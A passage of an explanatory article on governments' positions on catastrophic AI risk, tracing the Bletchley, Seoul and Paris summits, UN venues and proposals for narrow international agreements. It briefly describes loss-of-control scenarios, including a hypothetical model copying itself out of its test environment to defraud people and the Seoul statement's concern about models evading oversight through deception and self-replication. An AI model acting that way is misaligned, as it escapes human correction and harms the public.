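# Government positions on catastrophic AI risk, from Bletchley Park to the UN Global Dialogue

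## Catastrophic-risk language and how governments take positions on it

Government positions on catastrophic AI risk are states' public views on whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass death or the breakdown of vital systems, and on what states should do together to prevent it. Governments began taking such positions in large numbers in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They have since met at three more summits and in several United Nations bodies, and the United States and China have also held direct talks. Their positions are recorded mostly in declarations, resolutions, votes and speeches, which need careful interpretation because a government can endorse a phrase for many reasons.

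### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in November 2023 but is far behind the frontier today. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also defines the term by comparison with the best models of the day.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of vital systems. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would qualify, as would a cyberattack that cut off a whole country's electricity for weeks. A chatbot giving one patient dangerous medical advice would not qualify, even if the patient died.

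Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do grave harm. For example, a small terrorist group with modest laboratory skills might ask a model how to make a virus spread more easily and get advice that works. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of a model that, while being tested for autonomy, copies itself out of its secure environment and starts defrauding strangers on the internet. This scenario would become catastrophic only if the system were far more capable and nobody could shut down the copies.

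*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the scientific report that the Bletchley governments commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it classes biological and cyber risks as malicious use, and possible loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The evidence is uneven. BISI's briefing on the report, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), highlights the finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. Loss of control is harder to quantify, and a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as "hypothesized".

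The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters in diplomacy. Governments already have laws and agencies for dealing with terrorists and hackers, so they can recognize misuse by treating AI as another tool these groups might use, whereas recognizing loss of control requires them to accept a claim about the technology itself.

### The case for an agreement about catastrophe only

A binding agreement reduces a state's freedom to set its own policy, a loss that scholars of international relations call a sovereignty cost. This loss can be large with AI because, as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) pointed out, weaponised AI and some kinds of data mining affect national security. Supporters of an agreement limited to catastrophic risks want to keep the loss small. A government that would never let foreigners decide how its courts or hospitals use AI may still agree that nobody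 should release a model that helps terrorists build a pathogen.

The fullest version of the proposal comes from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) uses banking regulation as its model. After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed on shared standards, including extra capital requirements, for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and each state kept control of the rest of its banking rules. For AI, Stauffacher wants binding shared rules on loss of control and on the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and would decide everything else themselves, from content rules to industrial policy.

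Stauffacher would apply the core only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is ten to a hundred times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A model would also have to pass a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra safeguards or talks between states should begin. Here the threshold is ability well beyond the previous state of the art. Stauffacher takes this pairing from the banking rules, which identify the banks that matter to the whole system by their size and by a judgment of factors such as their complexity and their ties to other banks. The computing figure would need periodic review, because as algorithms improve it becomes a weaker guide to what a model can do. The argument from sovereignty is that a country gives up little freedom to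 choose its own path by promising to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country.

Other advocates share this logic but disagree about which risks to list. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign by the nonprofits CeSIA and The Future Society for outright international prohibitions, regards such red lines as the lowest common denominator among rival states. Yet its workshops produced six domains, including lethal autonomous weapons and children's safety. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that the two powers start with cyberattacks, weapons of mass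 destruction, and faulty code or advice that could wreck critical infrastructure, but it does not include loss of control.

Only cyberattacks and biological weapons appear on all four lists. The GCSP article puts uncontrollable systems under a heading about risks "nobody disputes" but calls them the most debated of the four risks. So the narrow agreement is firm on cyberattacks and biological weapons and weaker on loss of control.

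An agreement with a narrow subject can still require intrusive enforcement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has drafted an agreement with essentially one aim, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes as barring states from developing AI that may lead to superintelligence. To make compliance verifiable, states would have to consolidate and monitor large clusters of AI chips, monitor the chip supply chain, help others verify how the chips are used, and enable verification of limits on research. Few arms control treaties reach that far into civilian industry. Ball accepts that each country may use AI as it likes, short of truly catastrophic harm, but doubts that anyone could enforce even that limit without global surveillance of AI use.

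Compliance with some red lines is also hard to prove. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, favours red lines and distinguishes bans on what people may do with AI from bans on what a system may do, such as copying itself without permission. Bans on system behaviour require a developer to show in advance that the system will not cross the line. The essay concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot show this.

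Most countries build no frontier models and are most concerned with getting access to the technology. Stauffacher expects them to reject any regime that seems meant to stop them from catching up with the leading countries, and therefore ties the binding core of the agreement to funded access, on the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This may well be politically right, but it means that the narrow agreement would also require a broad one.

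How much outside intrusion a state will tolerate depends on how much it fears the risk. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points to states that considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk and so admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a degree of outside control without precedent in a voluntary agreement. Finke then assumes that states negotiating limits on AI would fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He bases this on a 2023 statement by leading AI figures and on the reasoning that states without this fear would not be negotiating. But governments ratify treaties, and whether they share the view of these scientists and executives is an open factual question. Governments' public positions are the most accessible evidence on it.

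### How a position becomes visible

Governments most often take a position by endorsing a non-binding text, which means formally supporting it, with or without a signature. The Bletchley text ends with a list of "countries represented", which a UK Government press release described as countries endorsing it. An endorsement shows that a government found the whole text acceptable, but not which part led it to take part. A state that joined because of the paragraph on development aid appears in the same list as one that joined because of the paragraph on catastrophe.

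Refusing to endorse a text is rarer than endorsing it and usually more informative, since a text without legal force commits a government to so little. But a refusal is easy to misread, because the government may object to a single phrase on trade or diversity, or may think the whole text too weak. Without a stated reason, a refusal shows only that the government found something about the text or its other signatories unacceptable.

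Votes give the clearest record of governments' positions. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto, according to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025). A recorded vote lists every state as for, against, abstaining or absent. But the Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, which leaves no record of individual states' positions, and an ordinary vote covers the whole resolution. Members can ask for a separate vote on one paragraph, which is about as close as diplomacy comes to a poll on a single idea.

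An explanation of vote is a statement in which a member says why it voted as it did, or what it does not accept in a text. It can show a member's position on particular words, which a vote alone rarely does. But governments write these statements for an audience, and most states give none. The Assembly's rules also bar the proposer of a text from explaining its vote, so the state that cares most may instead give its reasons in the speech introducing the draft.

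Absence from a summit is the weakest evidence of a government's position on catastrophic risk. Summits are by invitation, small foreign ministries lack staff, and a country can endorse a statement later, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the meeting. Stauffacher cites a UN count of 118 countries that belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives, but few people would conclude that all 118 object to the idea of catastrophic risk.

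Governments show most precisely what they want when they bargain over wording, for instance when a delegation has "catastrophic" replaced by "serious". This bargaining is also what outsiders see least, because negotiators seldom publish drafts, and comparing two leaked versions can show that a word was removed without showing who removed it.

### What legal force the texts have

Summit declarations are political statements with no legal force. No parliament ratifies them and no court applies them. Their drafters also tend to include qualifiers, such as "where appropriate" or a reference to national circumstances, that give governments room not to act. Governments often choose this form because it is quick and lets them change their minds about a technology they do not yet understand. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024,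 does bind the states that ratify it, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. Articles 10 to 17 of the UN Charter set out the Assembly's powers, and E-International Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* notes that the soft language of these articles leaves member states with no formal duty to carry out resolutions, or even to consider them. Stronger verbs in a resolution do not change this. In a 1985 study for the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, Krzysztof Skubiszewski treated the operative words of resolutions as inconclusive. Resolutions still carry political weight because all member states have had a say in them. Within the UN itself, the Assembly can act with full effect, including by approving spending and creating bodies. It used that power to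 set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports on evidence and makes no rules, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states.

Unlike other UN bodies, the Security Council can make decisions that member states must carry out, but speeches in its debates are not binding.

### Four questions to ask of a text

Texts from such different places are hard to compare by tone. Four plain questions help:

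1. Does the text name catastrophic harm?
2. Does it name loss of control?
3. Does it commit governments to common testing or thresholds?
4. Does it support an international body?

These four questions are a reading aid made for this comparison. No government or UN office uses them as a test, and a text that gets a yes on all four is not necessarily good policy.

An invented clause shows how these questions apply: "Participants recognise that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse, and will share testing methods where appropriate." The answer to the first question is yes, because the clause recognises that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The answer to the second is no, because misuse is the only route to harm it mentions. The third is closer, but the answer is still no, because sharing methods is not the same as applying common tests, and "where appropriate" lets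 any participant decline. The answer to the fourth is also no, because the clause mentions no institution.

A small edit to a text can change one answer without changing the others. Adding "or loss of human control" after "misuse" changes only the second answer, and replacing "will share testing methods where appropriate" with "will apply common tests before release" changes only the third. The answers also need not rise together. Governments can endorse a text that backs a new UN body for training and access but never mentions catastrophe, or one that warns of catastrophe but commits them to nothing. A single score from zero to four would hide these differences.

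### The venues, November 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Venue | Who takes part | Where positions show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Invited governments, companies, researchers | Declaration with a list of countries |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly, New York | All 193 member states | Resolution, statements |
| 14 May 2024 | United States–China talks, Geneva | Officials of both governments | Separate public accounts |
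| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Invited governments and companies | Declaration, ministerial statement |
| 1 July 2024 | UN General Assembly, New York | All 193 member states | Resolution, statements |
| 19 December 2024 | UN Security Council, New York | Council members and briefers | Speeches |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Invited governments, companies, civil society | Statement with a list of signatories |
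| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly, New York | All 193 member states | Resolution, statements |
| 24 September 2025 | UN Security Council, New York | Council members and other states | Speeches |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Invited governments, companies, civil society | Declaration with a list of countries |
| Spring 2026 | Summit of Presidents Trump and Xi | The United States and China | Separate public accounts |
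| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | All member states, with other participants | Speeches and written statements |
| September–November 2026 | UN General Assembly, 81st session, New York, and appeals by leaders outside it | All 193 member states; individual governments and officials | Speeches, votes, public calls |

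## Bletchley Park and Seoul: the first agreements on catastrophic harm

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, called the Bletchley summit mainly to produce a shared written account of AI's dangers. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given six days before the summit opened, he promised to push for "the first ever international statement about the nature of these risks". The dangers he listed ranged from terrorists with biological weapons to the possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. He put loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it. He declined to rush into regulation because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he offered a government institute to test models.

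### The guest list and the row over China

The UK kept the meeting small on purpose. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) promised "a small number of countries", along with companies, academics and civil society groups that had already done some thinking about the subject. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union ended up on the Bletchley Declaration:

- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda
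- Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile, the United States
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, the Republic of Korea, Singapore
- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom
- Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates

That leaves 165 of the UN's 193 members not named in the text. Twenty-one of them belong to the EU, which is named. The other 144 were not represented either individually or through the EU, and they include Russia, Mexico, South Africa, Pakistan and all but three African states. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists only confirmed attendees, so it doesn't show whether a particular country was invited and declined. The UK wanted a small meeting, so it probably never invited most of the 144.

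The UK's attendance list from the day before the summit does not quite match the countries named in the Declaration. The list included New Zealand but not Chile. The Declaration names Chile, but New Zealand did not add its name until October 2024.

The invitation to China caused a row inside Sunak's party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw it, Forrest and Devlin reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023). She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control, and that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said in remarks carried by HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* that Britain could not protect its public from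 AI while shutting out one of the leading AI nations, and Sunak argued much the same. Some of the party's China hawks agreed with them. The MP Bob Seely thought China might see what other countries were doing and then go its own way, but he still wanted it to take part.

In the end, Chinese officials could attend the summit on 1 November but not on 2 November, which Sunak reserved for companies and what he called like-minded governments. After China signed the Declaration, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that the critics who wanted China kept out and those who thought it would never agree to anything had both been wrong. This was a fair reply to those who had predicted no agreement, but it did not answer Truss, who had predicted that China would not keep one. The Declaration commits its signatories to so little that a breach would be hard to spot.

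### The Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration addresses catastrophe in a single sentence, which says the most significant capabilities of frontier models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Shortly before that, it attributes the substantial risks to intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. The signatories are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they add that frontier systems may amplify risks such as disinformation.

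The Bletchley Declaration does not mention nuclear weapons, chemical weapons or human extinction. Sunak had gone further in a speech a week earlier, when he quoted a statement by AI experts that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration's phrase "issues of control" is also vague. It could cover anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can shut down, so a government that regards loss of control as science fiction could sign the declaration without much discomfort.

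Most of the Bletchley Declaration covers topics other than catastrophic risk, including fairness, bias, privacy, the digital divide, the UN's development goals and help for poorer countries to build AI capacity. The signatories' agenda for frontier risk has two items: to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, and to build "respective risk-based policies", which means that each country writes its own. The Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times and refers twice to national circumstances. Among its firmest promises are to support a network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. It gives developers of frontier systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but the governments only encourage them to be open about their plans.

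The longest-lasting result of the full meeting was a separate agreement on science. Sunak had proposed a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries and organisations attending and modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the chair's statement on the subject, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Every country, including China, promised to nominate experts, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning computer scientist, agreed to chair the work. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out just before the Seoul summit, and the project became the *International AI Safety Report*. Agreeing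 to a review of the evidence commits a government to very little, which may be why every country at Bletchley supported it.

### The testing arrangement of 2 November

On the second day, a smaller group discussed who should test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. Ten companies also took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Eighteen countries named in the Declaration are not on the list, including China, India and Brazil.

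Under the arrangement, developers remain responsible for devising and running safety tests. The government of the country where a company develops a model has an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate it, before and after release. The tests should focus on capabilities that threaten national security or public safety, or that could significantly harm society. Governments plan to share the results with the countries where people will use the model, if they can do so safely. They also plan to work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

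The document's wording is weaker than Sunak's description of it as a landmark agreement to test models before release. The governments "plan" to do nearly everything in it, no company undertakes to hand over a model, and no government gains the power to stop a release. It is also a chair's statement, the host's record of what a session concluded, which carries less weight than a text that governments negotiate line by line. Unlike the Declaration, however, it describes a procedure with a rough division of labour.

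The UK and US governments backed the arrangement with new institutions. The UK turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The day before, at the US embassy in London, Harris (2023) had announced an American institute that would create standards for testing the safety of models (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Until then, as Sunak complained, only the companies that built new models had tested them for safety.

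### Seoul: the leaders' declaration

The Republic of Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. It produced three main documents, each with a different set of supporters, though news coverage tends to conflate them. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the texts of the two government documents.

Leaders met by video on 21 May and adopted the Seoul Declaration on behalf of the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing arrangement. The declaration treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and says a good deal about democratic values, the digital divide and cooperation with other international bodies. It does not use the words "catastrophic" or "severe", or address AI systems escaping human control. The leaders recognise that frontier AI developers have a particular responsibility,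 and they "note" the promises that companies had just made. The declaration was the summit's mildest text on risk, and the governments that adopted it host most of the frontier AI industry.

The annex to the leaders' declaration, the Seoul Statement of Intent, has more substance. In it, the same governments express a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" for the science of AI safety. Cooperation between their AI safety institutes, or equivalent bodies, "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and building evaluations and data sets together, so none of this is required. But the UK Government pointed out at the time that the United States, Japan and Singapore had already followed the UK in setting up institutes, and the network of safety institutes grew out of this page and a half of text.

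### Seoul: the ministers' statement

Technology ministers met in person the next day and issued the most specific statement on dangerous AI capabilities that any large group of governments had yet endorsed. They described two ways a frontier model could pose "severe risks". It might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Or it might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, using manipulation and deception, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

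The Seoul statement is much more specific than the Bletchley declaration about loss of control. Bletchley's "issues of control" could mean almost anything, whereas an evaluator can test whether a model deceives its operators or copies itself. The word "propensity" also extends the concern from what a model can do to what it tends to do. On misuse, the statement added chemical weapons but left cyberattacks, which the Bletchley signatories had singled out, off its examples of severe risk. It also dropped the word "catastrophic" in favor of "severe", which is a lower bar and a vaguer one, since the ministers never put a scale on it.

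The ministers also acknowledged that governments have a role in identifying the thresholds at which the risk from a model "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify these thresholds and define the capabilities that would lead a model to reach them, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers wrote only of a plan and an ambition, and they did not say that the thresholds would be the same in every country. They also planned to share evaluation data sets, again "as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing.

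Twenty-seven countries and the EU adopted the statement: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, the Republic of Korea, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement. The British and Australian governments both published lists of signatories that do not include it. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the main governments taking part in the ministers' sessions but not among those that adopted the statement. MLex's same-day news report, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk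 thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), also describes China as attending the meetings but not joining the agreement. In the one contrary account, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements in Seoul. The three governments' lists are stronger evidence about the ministerial statement. A Chinese company did sign the companies' commitments, which may have caused the confusion.

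China's absence from the ministers' statement is stronger evidence of its position than its absence from the testing arrangement, because the UK had kept it out of the Bletchley session that discussed testing. In Seoul, according to the British account, Chinese officials took part in the discussions on AI safety, but China did not sign the statement. The hosts gave no reason and said only that they looked forward to continued engagement, so the episode alone does not show whether China objected to the language on human oversight, the thresholds, or something else.

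### Seoul: the companies' commitments

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the third document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May. The British and Korean governments secured and announced the commitments. Nine of the companies are American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

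The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) commit to assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also commit to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless sufficiently reduced, give examples of such risks, and monitor how close their models are to the thresholds. Each company must explain in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If they cannot bring the risk back down, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a framework covering these commitments before the summit in France.

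The companies' promise to stop developing a model goes well beyond anything the governments promised. But each company decides which risks are intolerable, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and the text doesn't list any dangers. A company could comply with thresholds for biological weapons alone and none for loss of control. The commitments are voluntary, and a signatory may change its approach if it publicly explains why. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

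### Breadth against detail

Here are the four questions put to each text. "Partly" marks a text that comes close without a plain commitment.

| Text | Supporters | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Governments committed to common testing or thresholds | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes, as "issues of control" | No | No |
| Bletchley testing statement | 10 countries, EU, 10 companies | No | No | Partly: plan to work towards shared methods | No |
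| Seoul leaders' declaration, with annex | 10 countries, EU | No | No | No: joint evaluations only as a possibility | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 27 countries, EU | Partly: "severe risks", with chemical and biological weapons | Yes, as evasion of human oversight | Partly: plan to identify thresholds | No |
| Companies' commitments | 16 companies | Partly: "severe" and "intolerable" risks | No | No: each company sets its own | No |

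As the last column shows, none of the five texts supports an international body with a standing role over frontier AI. The network of institutes links national bodies, and the scientific report had a chair and contributors but no permanent organisation.

Twenty-eight countries agreed at Bletchley that AI might do catastrophic harm, while ten, chosen by the hosts, agreed on how to start testing for it. Because the hosts chose the smaller group, the comparison is not a fair test of the usual conclusion that more governments will recognise a risk than act on it, though there is some truth in that conclusion. Nothing in the official record suggests that the other eighteen countries read the testing statement and rejected it. The Seoul summit repeated the design. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the organisers worked from the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to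 the ministers' meeting. The size of the smaller group is much better evidence of whom the UK and Korea trusted with the subject than of who would have signed.

A better comparison is between the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, since the organisers invited much the same governments to both. The Seoul statement used far more exact language on control and introduced thresholds. Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign it, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. The EU's signature partly covers Ireland, and Brazil may not have sent a minister. The added detail therefore lost very few signatories, but one of them was China. Its absence weakens an agreement on frontier AI much more than the loss of one country in 28 suggests, because China has one of the two largest AI industries.

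The ministers added precise detail about the danger but left their own obligations vague. Neither document required any government to spend money or change a law, and many of the twenty-seven would probably have hesitated over one that did.

### The complaint that the summits ignored present harms

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that it was "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, set out their case. They objected that the summit focused on speculation about remote "existential risks" when people were already losing jobs to algorithmic decisions, facing unfair profiling for loans, and living under biometric surveillance. They objected just as much to the guest list, which included the companies building frontier systems but not the workers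 affected by AI. The signatories included Amnesty International and the largest trade union federations, among them the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

The American government was sympathetic to the complaint. Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity, and said these threats demanded global action. She then asked whether it was not also existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm removed him from his healthcare plan, or for a young father when biased facial recognition put him in prison. Her definition of AI safety included "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

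The hosts replied that the two concerns do not compete. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, given on the day the letter came out, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, named catastrophic risks and loss of control, agreed that some AI risks were "causing harm today", and called doing nothing the greatest risk of all. Sunak argued that the extreme outcomes, however unlikely, would be so serious that leaders had to act, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also shared the critics' distrust of the companies, to the extent that he did not want them to keep "marking their own homework".

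The hosts had a reasonable case on the summit's subject matter. The Declaration mentions bias, fairness and privacy, and its signatories call such issues "critically important", but critics could rightly answer that its agenda for further work covers only frontier AI. The hosts' reply on the guest list was weak. Two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, had places at Bletchley, but the list of attendees contains no trade union. Donelan praised the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the summit, for making sure that the voices of broader society were heard, but taking part in those events was not the same as attending the summit.

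By the Seoul summit, the agenda had widened to include innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The ministers opened the safety section of their statement with the need to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", and one of their sessions covered energy use, jobs and disinformation. It is hard to say whether the letter contributed to this change. Korea had its own interest in promoting its AI industry, and many of the governments involved had more to gain from access to AI than from talks about extreme risk.

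### What became of the thresholds

The ministers had hoped for proposals on thresholds in time for the Paris summit in February 2025, but experts there were still discussing what role thresholds should play. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a session that the British institute and the OECD held during the summit, where people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed this question with AI developers and others. The OECD had also run an expert survey and a public consultation. This was useful preparatory work, but the governments adopted no common threshold in Paris, almost nine months after the ministers' statement.

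The companies delivered more. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all published frameworks that say at what point the risks from their systems would become unacceptable. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked nine company policies published since its earlier review for the components it had found in the earlier policies. These included capability thresholds, security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), safeguards on deployed models, and conditions for halting deployment plans. IBM and Samsung published similar documents in response to Seoul. More organisations signed up too, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit opened.

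By early 2025, the companies had written thresholds for frontier AI. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, had said when the commitments came out that thresholds would need to be interoperable across companies and countries. The Seoul texts do not require this. Two developers can set different thresholds for the same danger, and no government at either summit had agreed to judge which was right.

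## The Paris summit of 2025 and the British refusal to sign

France hosted the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and changed its subject, replacing "Safety" in the title with "Action". The British had capped Bletchley at 100 people representing 30 countries, whereas Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* from CSIS. The larger crowd suited the French government, which wanted to attract investors, but made it much harder to agree on a text.

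### From safety to action

The organisers divided the work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trusted AI, and global governance. Extreme risks fell under trusted AI. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* argued that Bletchley had begun to build a scientific consensus and that the next job was to develop open technical solutions and common standards. It promised work on serious risks from malicious use and a review of the companies' voluntary commitments, but nothing on loss of control. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, said beforehand that there was no evidence of that risk yet.

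France said more about who would own and benefit from AI. The press kit warned that a few private companies were gaining control of the technology, and proposed a public interest platform to share datasets, open-source tools and training with countries that lacked them. It also called the industry's energy use untenable, citing forecasts of a tenfold rise between 2023 and 2026.

Investment got the most attention. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, announced €109 billion of private investment in France. He promised to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, and he changed Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug" to advertise French nuclear electricity. The next day he told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward, but he based his case for them more on copyright,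 children and public trust than on catastrophe.

### The final statement

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (a separate text from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026) runs to six numbered paragraphs. The English copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
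- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs and labour markets
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- better-coordinated international governance

The practical results were modest. Nine countries founded the public interest platform. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency. They also backed a network of observatories on AI's effects on work.

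The statement covers safety in one short paragraph, in which the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. The text does not mention catastrophic or severe harm, biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, systems that evade human oversight, or the capability thresholds that the Seoul ministers had planned to identify. As Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary*, it also does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, even though the report's first full edition had just come out.

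Last-minute bargaining did not remove this language. *Leaked* (2025), from the AI policy publication Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January, which critics were already saying ignored extreme risks. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a draft sent to EU delegations on 7 February, and its safety paragraph is identical to the one in the final text. The only change of substance after that date replaced a sentence about mapping the existing areas of AI governance with one taking note of discussions elsewhere.

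The answers to the four questions are almost the reverse of those for Bletchley:

| Question | Bletchley Declaration | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Names catastrophic harm | Yes | No |
| Names loss of control | Yes, as "issues of control" | No |
| Commits governments to common testing or thresholds | No | No |
| Supports an international body | No | Yes: a UN scientific panel and global dialogue |

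The "yes" in the last row means only that the Paris signatories reaffirmed the decision to start the panel and the dialogue. Governments had already made that decision in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024.

### The signatories

The list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), which the French presidency issued on 11 February, has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission:

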